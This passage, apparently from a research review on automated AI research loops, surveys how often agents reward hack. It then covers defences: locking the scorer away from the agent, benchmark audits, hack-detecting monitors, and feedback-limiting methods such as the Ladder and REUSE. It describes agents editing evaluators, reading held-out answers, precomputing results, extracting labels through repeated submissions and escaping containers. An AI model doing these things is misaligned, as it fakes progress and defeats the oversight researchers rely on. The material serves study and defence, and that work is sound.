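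The harness, the software around a model, can also affect how often the model cheats. Phan and colleagues ran six models a second time, replacing each developer's own harness with a general-purpose one. The average cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6% for Muse Spark 1.3 but barely changed for GPT-6 Astra, going from 51.7% to 49.2%. A laboratory that wants to know how often its research agents cheat has to test them in the harness it uses.

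Some of what *CheatBench* counts as cheating is also debatable. In the mathematics tasks, the agent must prove an open conjecture independently, and a background page links to a document that claims to contain a proof. The benchmark counts opening that document as cheating. In ordinary research, reading a claimed proof is sensible, and a user who only wanted the theorem might be pleased. Phan and colleagues respond that each prompt makes the expectation of independent work clear, as a job interview does without listing every forbidden act. They avoided explicit bans because a ban may signal to the agent that someone is checking for that behavior. The high cheating rates therefore show how readily agents use available material when the rules are implied, but are weaker evidence of how often agents would break an explicit rule.

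The wording of a task can considerably change how often agents cheat. In a chess task, Phan and colleagues replaced a request to beat the best current chess algorithms with one to demonstrate chess ability against other players. Cheating fell sharply, probably because some agents had reasonably read the original request as permission to use a chess program.

The rates do not show a simple trend over time either. METR had the impression in 2025 that o3 cheated substantially more than earlier models, though it had not measured this. On matched *CheatBench* tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models, and acted on fewer of those they found. Models that search better thus have more opportunities to cheat. But Claude Opus 5.5, a recent and very capable model, has the lowest rate in the table. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score means only that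 an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

### Loops with little or less cheating

Prasad and colleagues also ran Karpathy's *autoresearch* with five agents and saw no cheating. They then increased the pressure by telling agents that the results were for a funding demonstration, cutting the computing time and setting unreachable targets, and still found no clear case. They did only a few runs because each one is expensive. The result is still informative because many people use this loop and the agents can see its evaluation code.

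They credit its strict procedure, which includes logging every experiment. In a post-training experiment, adding an instruction to log results reduced cheating from two of three runs to none of three. But their main benchmark requires the same kind of logging, and agents still took the shortcuts in more than half of the runs. A stronger explanation may be their observation that an agent in *autoresearch* can always find another small setting to adjust, so it never runs out of legitimate ways to make progress.

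The strongest evidence that optimization can reduce reward hacking comes from *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The team at Weco AI, a company that sells research agents, built a loop that rewrites a research agent's code. The loop changes how the agent searches, what it remembers and how it picks its final answer, but the language model stays the same. Each new version works on a fixed set of research tasks, and the loop keeps it only if its results on hidden data beat those of the best version so far. In eight days, the loop tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

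Srikanth and colleagues then tested three versions of the agent on GPU kernels, a kind of task the loop had not used. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast as the original in isolation but crashed or lost more than half of the speedup inside a real training program. The starting agent reward hacked on 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and training program, a version from midway through the run on 39%, and the final version on 32%. The company's own agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, also reward hacked on 39%.

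Unlike METR's measure, this one detects kernels that fail to deliver their speed in use, for whatever reason, so it mostly covers shortcuts and gains that do not transfer. The sample is also small, at 38 combinations. The percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 of them, and the final version beat the engineers' agent by only three. The fall from 21 to 12 is about twice its standard error if the combinations are independent, but they may not be, because a kernel can appear in more than one training program. The developers measured their own system, and nobody has yet repeated the test.

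The decline is still informative because the loop never selected for it. It probably happened because the loop judged each agent on data the agent could not see, so inflating the visible score gained nothing and rewrites that encouraged robust solutions had an advantage. In the final version, every request for code includes a reminder that a hidden test will decide the score. Srikanth and colleagues do not know which of the rewrites caused the change. One plausible candidate, a rule that penalizes suspiciously high scores, did not change the agent's choice in any of the test runs they replayed.

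Another accepted rewrite added a patch that stopped one task's faulty scoring script from crashing on all of its test cases whenever a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues present this as a repair, and their description supports that, since the patch let the remaining cases count as intended. But the loop could affect how the script ran, and the repair probably raised the agent's own grade. The acceptance rule checked only whether the grade went up, so it could also have accepted a harmful change.

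## Locking and auditing the scorer

The standard defence against tampering is to run the scorer where the agent cannot reach it. The agent works in its own container, an isolated software environment, and submits an artifact such as a program, a trained model or a file of predictions. A process outside the container copies the artifact and scores it on data the agent cannot read.

*VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which a research agent repeatedly improves another AI system, applies this design to a whole research loop. The research agent and the grading service run in separate containers, and the agent has no external network access. While it works, the agent can request validation scores through a controlled interface. At the end, it chooses one candidate, which the grading service runs once on the test tasks without returning any feedback.

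### What has to be out of reach

A score depends on more than the labels, and an agent that can change any of the things it depends on can tamper.

| Kept outside the agent's container | Tampering this stops |
|---|---|
| Labels and test data | Reading the answers or training on them |
| Code that computes the metric | Editing the scorer to report a better number |
| Clock | Altering the timer so that slow code looks fast |
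| Logs and the recorded score | Overwriting the result or deleting evidence of how the agent got it |

An agent can also leave useful things behind, such as running processes or stored results. When o3 computed the result of METR's training script in advance, the trick worked only if the stored result was still there at scoring time. A locked harness for Karpathy's autoresearch would copy only train.py, the file the agent may edit, into a fresh container. It would then time the run itself and compute the loss with its own copy of the evaluation code.

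*sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior-level software engineering, takes similar precautions. Its harness stops leftover processes before grading and copies in the grading criteria only after the agent has finished. It reads the grade from the grader's own output rather than from a file, which the agent could have modified. It also compares the grader's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the program, with that of the official release.

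Isolation can fail because of a simple configuration error, so it needs testing too. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), a trusted host fetches a marker from the scorer's network before every run, and the harness confirms that the agent cannot get the same marker over the network or from its files. The host's fetch shows that the server is running, since the agent would also fail to reach a server that was switched off. If any part of the check fails, the run does not start.

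### Open and locked workspaces compared

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured the effect of these locks using three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. They tested for evaluator tampering, which means changing the code that computes or reports the metric, and train/test leakage, which means reading held-out data during training.

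Each task ran in four kinds of workspace. The first had no protection, the second computed the score with an external, unmodified copy of the evaluation code, the third blocked training code from reading test files, and the fourth combined both protections. A scripted attacker always tried both to alter the evaluation code and to read the test files during training. "Natural" agents, built on two small open models, TinyLlama and Qwen, were told only to improve the metric.

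| Workspace | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Natural runs compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scorer locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test files blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each lock stopped one kind of compromise and had no effect on the other. The zeros for tampering are partly by design, because a locked workspace replaces whatever score the agent reports with the trusted one. An agent can still edit its copy of the evaluator, but the edit doesn't change the final score.

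The natural agents never read test data during training, so all of their compromises were tampering. The 50% rate is a poor guide to other agents. Both models had the same rate, and Atinafu and Cohen used two agent designs in equal numbers, so one design may have edited the evaluator nearly every time and the other almost never. Both models are also far weaker than those used in current research loops.

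In control runs where no agent changed anything, full locking added about 2% to the median run time. With natural agents, locking the scorer added 25% to 31%, which Atinafu and Cohen attribute to extra checks and more rounds of evaluation. With that much overhead, autoresearch would complete a little over nine experiments an hour instead of 12. The percentage overhead should be smaller for long training runs if most of it comes from scoring, because scoring time doesn't grow with training time.

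Their file log can miss reads by programs that the training code launches, and they did not test escapes from the operating system's restrictions.

### Scoring code without trusting it

The scorer often has to run the agent's code, which can interfere with the tests. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) introduces SplitBench, which separates running the tests from judging the results. The submitted code runs in a fresh container that SplitBench treats as hostile. A trusted program outside the container sends in test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected answers. Those answers never enter the container, so code that took it over would still have to return the right outputs to pass.

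Coding agents converted two existing benchmarks to this design, succeeding on 180 of 202 tasks at a median cost of about $10 each. The original graders and SplitBench agreed 98.7% of the time when scoring the same work. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent being graded had changed or added test files, which the original grader then used.

Houlamy and colleagues then told Claude Opus 5.5 to pass the converted tasks without solving them. It had access to the grading code in half of the attempts. Claude completed 307 attempts and passed in 64. None of the 64 exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself, and 47 succeeded because the original tests were too weak. But Claude had been told not to try to escape its container, and SplitBench assumes that the container is secure. OpenAI's agents escaped from a container in the July 2026 incident, and a similar escape would defeat this defence.

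SplitBench also excludes tasks with a speed target, because it scores only outputs. This is a serious gap for research loops, which are often scored on speed. An outside clock can measure the time between sending inputs and receiving correct outputs. This works for a training run that lasts minutes, but it is imprecise for a GPU kernel that finishes in milliseconds.

Validation loss is also hard to protect because the text the model must predict is also its input. If the scorer gives submitted code the whole text, the code receives the answers too. The scorer could reveal one token at a time, which is slow, or accept only trained weights and run them in trusted model code. But autoresearch lets the agent invent new architectures, and the second option would prevent that.

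### Auditing the scorer before use

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that many existing scorers lack this protection. Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the team's test agent solved no tasks, yet scored 100% on five of eight well-known agent benchmarks and roughly 100% on a sixth. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general AI assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use.

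These figures show that a high score alone cannot prove that an agent solved anything. They do not show that published scores are false, because the test agent was looking for weaknesses, while an ordinary agent mostly tries to do the task. But a research loop that optimizes such a score for days has many opportunities to find the same weaknesses.

The team's later paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), extends the audit to ten benchmarks and reports 219 flaws found by BenchJack, an automated auditor. The team sorted past reward-hacking incidents into eight recurring kinds of flaw. They used these to guide BenchJack's search and to write a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for designers to answer before release. The questions cover topics such as isolation, the handling of untrusted input and the agent's permissions.

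Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack to alternately attack and repair benchmarks. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, the share of tasks it could cheat on fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. The same tool made the repairs and measured their success, so a stronger attacker might still find more exploits. Repairs worked less well where the agent and scorer shared an environment. Houlamy and colleagues report that BenchJack still found working exploits in two such benchmarks after a round of patching.

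A laboratory can audit its own scorer before starting an automated research loop. Houlamy and colleagues tested every task converted for SplitBench with several kinds of submission. A known solution had to pass, an unchanged starting file and deliberate attacks had to fail, and plausible wrong answers had to get the same verdict the original grader gave them. The original graders accepted 230 of the 429 attacks. SplitBench accepted none, though the agents that converted the tasks also wrote the attacks.

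### Finding false gains afterwards

An audit cannot find every flaw in advance, so laboratories also look for cheating in finished runs. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared three ways to detect it. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 difficult programming-contest problems, with visible test cases that the agents could edit. People then reviewed the submissions that at least one method had flagged.

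- Hidden tests: the researchers held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. Fourteen submissions passed the visible cases and failed a hidden one, but four of these were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three programs that relied on rough guesses passed everything, because the hidden cases were no more thorough than the visible ones.
- File-edit checks: a program flagged any change to the test files. Most of the flags came from Gemini deleting a test script after its correct solution had passed, which gained it nothing.
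- AI judges: a language model read the problem and the final program. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution and missed no known case of cheating.

AI judges did best, but the evidence is limited. The comparison of judges included only 12 confirmed cases, and people did not check most of the submissions that every method had passed. It also used contest programs, which are short. For longer tasks, Gabor and colleagues cite METR's results, in which a GPT-5 judge wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs and missed 16.7% of the reward hacks. METR found reward hacking in 2.3% of GPT-5's runs. At those rates, the judge would flag about 19 of the 23 real cases in 1,000 runs, along with 45 honest runs, so fewer than a third of its flags would be correct.

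Research logs are much harder to check than contest programs. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) built HackBench from 169 logs that contain reward hacking by agents working on machine-learning research tasks. A typical log has over a million characters and 264 commands, and a median of one command is part of a hack. By comparison, the logs in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) have a median of 26 messages.

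Eight language models acted as monitors and had to identify the exact commands that made up the hack. Claude Opus 5 did best. On average, 70% of the commands it flagged were part of the hack, and it found 73% of the hack's commands. Its F1 score, which is high only when both figures are high, was 65 out of 100. The other models scored between 32 and 61.

Only 41 of HackBench's 169 logs contain hacks that agents committed on their own. In early trials, agents rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly forbade it, so Li and colleagues had a language model insert hacks into the other 128 logs and adjust the later output to match. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked whether the inserted commands were hacks. As monitors, the same two models scored only 52 and 51, which suggests that finding a hack in a long log is much harder than recognizing one when shown it. HackBench has no honest logs,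 so it cannot measure how often a monitor flags honest runs.

Records that the agent does not control make detection easier. In *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), the harness recorded events such as which files reached the scorer and where the score came from. Using these records, the system gave a verdict on seven in eight runs, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. A model that read only the agent's log and the final outcome was 36% accurate. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks on which a verdict required evidence from the run itself.

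*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) uses planted traps. The harness hides a solution or test file where the agent can find it and records whether the agent opens it. Every flagged agent did open the file, but the method detects only cheating that involves the planted files, so the measured rates are lower bounds.

### What a locked scorer lets through

Zheng and colleagues also estimated how much isolating the scorer could have reduced cheating. They traced 419 episodes of reward hacking in 178 tasks and checked which of six common protections would have blocked each one. For four of their seven types of weakness, running the scorer in a separate environment would have blocked the exploits in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. These estimates come from past runs, and an agent blocked from using one exploit might have tried another.

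Two weaknesses remained under every protection. The first is a scorer that treats an error as a pass. Houlamy and colleagues found one original grader that passed submissions when its tests had crashed. Designers can fix this by counting every error as a failure. The second is a test that accepts work that does not do what the task intended, which isolation cannot correct.

Shortcuts belong to this second type, and Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents found several even though a remote server scored their work. Li and colleagues point out that an agent can often infer how a scorer works even when the scorer runs elsewhere on held-out data.

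Isolation does not reduce luck either, because picking the best of many candidates and the majority-vote construction both need only the scores.

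## Limiting what each evaluation reveals

Even when the scorer is locked, each result it returns gives the agent some information about the test items. On this view, a test set becomes less useful as that information influences the search, so how much each evaluation reveals matters more than how often the set is used.

The argument that bounds the error for a list of fixed candidates shows how much difference it can make whether an agent sees exact scores or only "keep" or "reject". Suppose an agent submits one candidate in each of 199 rounds to a test of 10,000 items. If it sees an exact score every time, there are 10,001^199 possible histories, and identifying one takes about 2,600 bits. If it sees only "keep" or "reject", and the evaluator has kept ten candidates, there are about 2 × 10^16 possible histories, or 54 bits. At 95% confidence, the bound allows the next candidate's score to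 be off by up to 30 percentage points with exact scores and up to 4.5 with "keep" or "reject".

### Capping the number of submissions

The simplest restriction is a limit on how many times an agent may submit. Competition sites such as Kaggle rely mainly on submission limits, although they limit the rate rather than the total.

Capping the number of submissions helps against attacks that need many scores. With ten submissions instead of 400, the majority-vote construction gains about one percentage point on 10,000 two-way questions instead of about six. Caps do much less to reduce the inflation from picking the luckiest candidate. The best of ten equally good candidates scores about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, compared with about 2.7 for the best of 150.

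Wen and colleagues report that in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, any cap much looser than ten submissions failed to stop the gaming. The agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and gamed the score in the same ways. The paper gives no figures for each cap, but the methods it describes make the finding plausible. An agent that always picks the most common answer needs one submission, and one that extracts five labels needs about six. In Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent running 12 experiments an hour would reach a ten-submission cap in 50 minutes.

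### The reusable holdout

Another approach is to let the agent ask as often as it likes but give away less each time. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a well-known method of this kind in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The analyst can read a training set, while the evaluator keeps a second set, the holdout, private. When the analyst asks how accurate a model is, the evaluator takes these steps:

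1. Compute the model's accuracy on both sets.
2. Check whether the two differ by more than a threshold, after adding a little random noise to the comparison.
3. If they do not, report the training accuracy.
4. If they do, report the holdout accuracy with some noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose the threshold is three points. If a model scores 82.0% on the training set and 81.4% on the holdout, the analyst gets the answer 82.0% and learns only that the two figures roughly agree. If the scores are 95% and 81%, the analyst gets an answer near 81% and uses one unit of budget. An analyst whose models do not overfit can therefore ask very many questions.

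The method suits modern neural networks less well, because they often fit their training data far better than new data. On nearly every question, that gap would exceed the threshold and use up budget. A laboratory could use a separate validation set for the comparison instead of the training set, but the agent would gradually overfit that too.

Blum and Hardt explain that, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve efficiently, no practical algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² adaptively chosen questions on n items.

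### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt avoid that limit by promising less. A leaderboard only has to say how good the best submission so far is, so their Ladder keeps one number accurate and says nothing new about the rest. The organizer chooses a step size η (eta), and the scores are losses between 0 and 1, where lower is better. For each submission, the Ladder does the following:

1. Compute the submission's loss on the private test set.
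2. If it is lower than the published best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

With η = 0.01 and a published best of 0.20, a submission with a loss of 0.195 gets the answer 0.20. One with 0.188 gets 0.19, which becomes the new best. A third with 0.184 also gets 0.19, because only a loss below 0.18 would have set a new best.

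The published best can improve only about 1/η times before it reaches zero, and in every other round the analyst receives a number she already had. A complete history therefore consists of a short list of the rounds in which the best changed, with the new values. For k submissions, that list takes at most

(1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits.

A larger η leaks less but makes the published number coarser. With the best compromise, the gap between the published number and the true loss of the best submission is, with high probability, of order

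(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

where n is the number of test items. The number of submissions enters only through a logarithm, whereas a leaderboard that reports every score can be wrong by order √(k/n).

The guarantee is loose at ordinary benchmark sizes. With 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the formulas in Blum and Hardt's proof allow an error of about 16 percentage points. A million submissions raise this only to about 19, so the bound is more useful for showing how slowly the error grows than for estimating its size in practice.

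Blum and Hardt simulated their majority-vote attack on a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by at least one standard error of the difference, calculated item by item. The attacker's final score was no more inflated than the best of k random guesses would be, because new records soon become rare and the attacker collects only a few useful answers.

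The same version had little effect on honest entrants. When Blum and Hardt used it to recompute the leaderboard of a Kaggle competition from 1,785 submissions, only a few neighbouring entries in the top ten changed places, and those differences were not statistically significant. They call the one-standard-error margin a heuristic because it does not correct for repeated or adaptive testing.

### Adding noise

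*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds random noise both to the comparison with the previous best and to each published leaderboard score. This reduces the worst-case error from order n^(−1/3) to order n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error then takes about 5.7 times as many test items instead of eight.

The proof relies on differential privacy, a property first developed to protect personal data. An algorithm is differentially private if replacing any single record barely changes the probability of each possible output. If the records are test items and an agent learns about them only through feedback from such an algorithm, the agent is very unlikely to find a model whose score on those items is far from its true accuracy.

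Hardt also proves that no leaderboard can beat the original rate if its published scores stay close to the measured ones, as the Ladder's do. He describes a practical attack that strongly biases the Ladder but fails against the noisy version. This protection would give a research loop less exact scores, which matters most when the improvements are small.

### Several criteria

A benchmark with several criteria, such as accuracy on different tasks, has a different best model for each way of weighting them.

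Allouah and Duchi show that an organizer can't simply apply the Ladder to whichever weighting a user requests. Suppose the leaderboard holds a model with a loss of 0 on task A and 1 on task B, and a new model has a loss of 1 on task A and 0 on task B. A user who cares only about task A sees no improvement, so the Ladder would discard the new model. The next user may care only about task B, on which the discarded model has zero loss.

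Their Frontier Ladder therefore keeps a model if it clearly improves on the earlier ones under any permitted weighting, and adds noise to the test and to the scores it stores. This works well with a few criteria but cannot prevent the square-root growth in test-set size that comes with many criteria. That growth remains in the worst case even if the leaderboard names only the best model and publishes no scores. A developer can submit pairs of models designed so that seeing which one wins reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question about the test data, then work out a score from a series of such answers.

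A margin also protects less well when there are several criteria. Allouah and Duchi simulated an attack on HELM Capabilities, a benchmark with five tasks. When the leaderboard published only an overall score, requiring an improvement of half a point cut the rate of false winners from 56% to 8%. When it also published task scores, the same margin cut the rate only from 93% to 67%. A research loop that returns a separate score for each task is closer to the second case.

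### REUSE

The Ladder controls the error in a published score, but a research loop mainly needs to know whether a candidate is better than the incumbent. Sun and colleagues designed REUSE for that decision. The agent sees its full results on a separate development set, but from the private test set it learns only whether REUSE kept or rejected each candidate. REUSE guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement on the distribution the test items come from.

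REUSE first runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same test items and keeps only the items that exactly one of them gets right. If the candidate is no better, it should win at most about half of these. A sign test gives the probability that a fair coin would do at least as well as the candidate did. For example, if 500 of 10,000 items remain and the candidate wins 286 of them, that probability is about 1 in 1,300.

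One such test would suffice for a candidate fixed in advance. To allow for a loop's adaptive choices, Sun and colleagues consider every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. Once the agent's random choices and development data are fixed, each sequence determines one incumbent and one set of candidates. These can be determined without looking at the test items, so an ordinary sign test is valid for each of them.

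REUSE then divides its total error allowance among all the comparisons that could arise. Each comparison receives

δ = α × w × v / ( C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1) )

where t is the current round, p is the number of promotions so far and K is the number of candidates per round. The table gives the meaning of each part and its value for α = 0.05 and K = 8.

| Part | Meaning | Round 1 | Round 200 after ten promotions |
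|---|---|---|---|
| α | Permitted chance of any false promotion in the whole run | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| w = 1/(t(t+1)) | Share of the allowance for this round | 1/2 | 1/40,200 |
| v = 1/((p+1)(p+2)) | Share for this number of earlier promotions | 1/2 | 1/132 |
| C(t−1, p) | Ways to place p promotions among the earlier rounds | 1 | 2.1 × 10^16 |
| K^(p+1) | Ways to choose the candidate promoted each time, multiplied by the K candidates now on trial | 8 | 8.6 × 10^9 |
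| δ | Allowance for one comparison | 0.0016 | 5 × 10^−35 |

The shares w sum to 1 over all rounds, and the shares v sum to 1 over all numbers of promotions, so the δ values for all possible comparisons sum to at most α. REUSE uses half of each δ for the sign test and the other half for a lower limit on the size of the gain.

### The smallest gain REUSE can detect

A smaller δ demands stronger evidence. Sun and colleagues show that the smallest true improvement REUSE can reliably detect is approximately

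√( 2d × ln(2/δ) / n )

where d is the share of items on which the two programs disagree. Take d = 0.05 and n = 10,000. In round 1, ln(2/δ) is 7.15, so the smallest detectable gain is √(0.1 × 7.15 / 10,000) = 0.0085, or 0.85 points. In round 200 after ten promotions, ln(2/δ) is 79.6, and the result is 0.028, or 2.8 points.

The candidate has to win about 293 of the 500 disputed items in the first case and about 391 in the second. The formula is an approximation. The exact sign test is slightly less strict and accepts a measured gain of about 0.7 points in round 1.

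Most of the increase comes from the promotions. With no promotions by round 200, the threshold would be only 1.3 points. Keeping the threshold at 0.85 points after ten promotions would take about 111,000 test items instead of 10,000.

A simpler allowance might not be safe. Sun and colleagues prove that for a broad class of rules, the required evidence must grow in much this way with the number of promotions. Otherwise, an agent that learns only the keep-or-reject decisions can force a false promotion. It attaches a meaningless change to each small real improvement, notes which combinations are accepted, and then submits the meaningless changes from those combinations together. This is the majority-vote idea again, using decisions instead of scores. Their proof uses graded scores, so the result may not hold for pass/fail tests.

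### The REUSE experiment

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with seven other promotion rules on the forest-land task. Each rule ran for 200 rounds with 30 random seeds at each of two test-set sizes. The table shows the final program's average improvement, in points, and the number of promotions that did not improve accuracy on separate data.

| Rule | Gain, 2,000 items | False promotions | Gain, 10,000 items | False promotions |
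|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best-scoring candidate | 7.04 | 75 of 390 | 7.19 | 71 of about 426 |
| Build on one of the four best programs so far | 6.72 | 89 of 429 | 6.85 | 59 of about 411 |
| Test each candidate at p < 0.05 | 6.45 | 4 of 193 | 7.23 | 3 of about 243 |
| Bonferroni correction | 2.35 | 0 of 38 | 6.90 | 0 of about 195 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 of 97 | 7.19 | 0 of about 177 |

REUSE made no false promotions, while the worst of the other rules had a false-promotion rate of 20.7% (89 of 429). On average, REUSE's final programs came within 0.04 points of the best rule's at both sizes. With 2,000 items, however, that average depends on four of the 30 runs, which gained 9.7 to 10.8 points, more than any run of any other rule. The other 26 gained about 6.5 points on average.

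The false promotions did little harm here, since the rule that made 75 of them performed as well as REUSE. An ordinary significance test on each candidate removed about 95% of the false promotions, and with 10,000 items it did as well as REUSE. REUSE's advantage is a guarantee that holds for any agent that meets its conditions, including one much better at exploiting feedback than the small Qwen model in this experiment. That model chose settings for standard classifiers, a far simpler task than writing a new training method.

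REUSE also rarely used its private set. Its agent accumulated changes in a draft and submitted it only when it was clearly better than the incumbent on 20,000 development examples. In a follow-up with 2,000 test items, the agent submitted about four times per run. The error allowance then has to cover only those four submissions, with one candidate each. On 10,000 items, a fourth submission, following three promotions, would need a gain of about one point instead of 2.8.

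Sun and colleagues also tried a version that used the private set in every round. It still made no false promotions, but it made only 30 promotions in 30 runs with 2,000 items and 100 with 10,000 items. Much of REUSE's good final performance therefore seems to come from the large development set, which let the agent combine several small gains before submitting them.

### What limited feedback costs

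Strict rules miss small real gains. In the forest-land runs with 2,000 items, the rule that kept the best-scoring candidate gained about half a point per promotion, while REUSE gained 2.2 points. Every change REUSE kept was worth at least 1.2 points. If a task offered only half-point improvements that couldn't be combined before testing, REUSE would have almost nothing to promote. Karpathy's 11% speedup came from about 20 changes, averaging roughly half a percent each.

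REUSE can also certify much less progress than it makes. Its guaranteed minimum for a whole run is the sum of the lower limits on each promotion's gain. In ten further runs with 2,000 items, the guaranteed minimum averaged 0.74 points, while the programs improved by 6.38.

The agent also loses diagnostic detail. A list of failed test items would help it find a bug, and with even an exact score it could tell whether a rejected idea had nearly worked. Wen and colleagues noticed during development that agents do better when they can inspect training logs and other signs of why an idea failed, because they can then repair the idea instead of dropping it. REUSE leaves those logs available and reports detailed results on the development set, including error rates for 14 subsets of the data, but it doesn't explain rejections on the private set.

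The guarantee fails if information about the test data reaches the agent in some other way. This happens if a researcher reads the guaranteed minimum halfway through a run and then rewrites the agent's instructions, or if a developer trained the agent's underlying model on the test items. The guarantee also covers only improvement on data like the test data, so a shortcut that works on all such data will pass.

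All of these methods need many items, and REUSE needs enough for both a development set and a private set. If a laboratory keeps 250 of its 500 long programming tasks private, two versions of an agent whose results differ on 5% of tasks will differ on about 12 of the private ones. Even for the first submission, with a single candidate, REUSE would require the new version to do better on 11 of those 12.

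## Whether measured gains hold up on larger models and in real use

Locking the scorer and limiting feedback do not ensure that a gain transfers to larger models or real use. Automated research loops mostly search on small models, so much of their value depends on whether their findings hold on larger ones.

### Training methods retested at larger scale

An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's numerical parameters during training. Swapping one for another takes little code, which makes optimizers a natural target for a research loop. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) retested 11 of them on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. When every optimizer got an equally thorough search for good settings, most of the advantage that earlier papers had claimed over AdamW, the usual choice, disappeared. Rankings also often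 changed over the course of training, and a five-minute run, like those in autoresearch, covers only the early part. The best alternatives kept a modest lead, but it shrank as models grew, to a 1.1× speedup at 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size in the study.

Optimizer rankings also change with scale. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), MARS rose to second place when the model grew to 583 million parameters and the batches became much larger, while Signum and Lion scaled poorly. An automated research loop that chose optimizers by their results on the smaller models might have dropped MARS.

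Some gains fail to hold up only at a later stage of training, such as fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compared models pretrained with AdamW and with a newer optimizer, Muon, by fine-tuning them on mathematics questions. After 2.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the Muon models learned the mathematics better and forgot less of their earlier training. With more pretraining data, AdamW did better on both measures, and it overtook Muon with less data in larger models. A loop that pretrained each candidate briefly would therefore pick the wrong optimizer for a long run that ends in fine-tuning.

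Narang and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 published changes to the Transformer, the standard language model design, and found that most did not help under controlled conditions. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 newer changes in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with each change, using the same data and settings, and compared average accuracy on 12 benchmarks.

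Repeat runs of the unmodified model had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. Six changes beat the baseline by more than twice that, but only Softpick, which gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which gained 0.7, remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. At 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm became unstable and did not finish training in any of three attempts. Softpick trained normally and kept its advantage.

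Even Softpick's gain is less certain than it looks, because three baseline runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. Comparing three Softpick runs directly with three baseline runs gave p = 0.0053, which becomes 0.10 after the same correction for 19 comparisons. However, seven changes that scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters also did so at 3 billion, although their order changed. The small-scale results were therefore a fair guide to which changes were harmless, but not to which was best.

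An AI agent ran into the same problem in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026). It tuned an image model with 5.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10, then moved to a 22-million-parameter model on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Removing mixup, a method that trains on blends of two pictures, had raised accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10, but restoring it raised accuracy by 0.77 points on CIFAR-100. The agent had kept its old settings without noting that the scale had changed, and it rechecked them only after a person prompted it. The paper recommends recording the model and data on which each finding held, and retesting the most important findings whenever either changes.

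### The case for small experiments

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that small models are useful and that poor tuning makes them misleading. They tried to predict the loss of larger models from models with 4 to 34 million parameters, the smallest of which train in under an hour on one processor. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no regular relationship between size and loss. A rough relationship appeared with 64 combinations and became accurate with 256.

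Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries a few settings on a small model will often compare a well-tuned version of one idea with a badly tuned version of another.

This partly supports automated research, since a loop can run hundreds of trials per idea more easily than a person can. But it also suggests why genuine gains shrink on larger models. A better learning rate for a small model may fix a problem that a larger model barely has. Zhao and colleagues gave every design the same settings, so some of the changes that failed might have helped with settings of their own, and HybridNorm might have trained stably.

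Lourie and colleagues make weaker claims about exact predictions than about qualitative ones. Using small models, they correctly found that pre-normalization, one way of placing a Transformer's normalization layers, works better as models grow. Forecasting the loss at a much larger size was less reliable, because small errors in the fitted curve compound.

### Lower loss without better performance

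Lourie and colleagues assume that loss is a good guide to ability as long as the training data stay the same. They rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal loss had equal capabilities even when their size, settings and design differed.

Three of the failures in Zhao and colleagues' experiment do not fit that rule, although all the models saw the same data:

| Change | Validation loss compared with baseline | Benchmark accuracy compared with baseline |
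|---|---|---|
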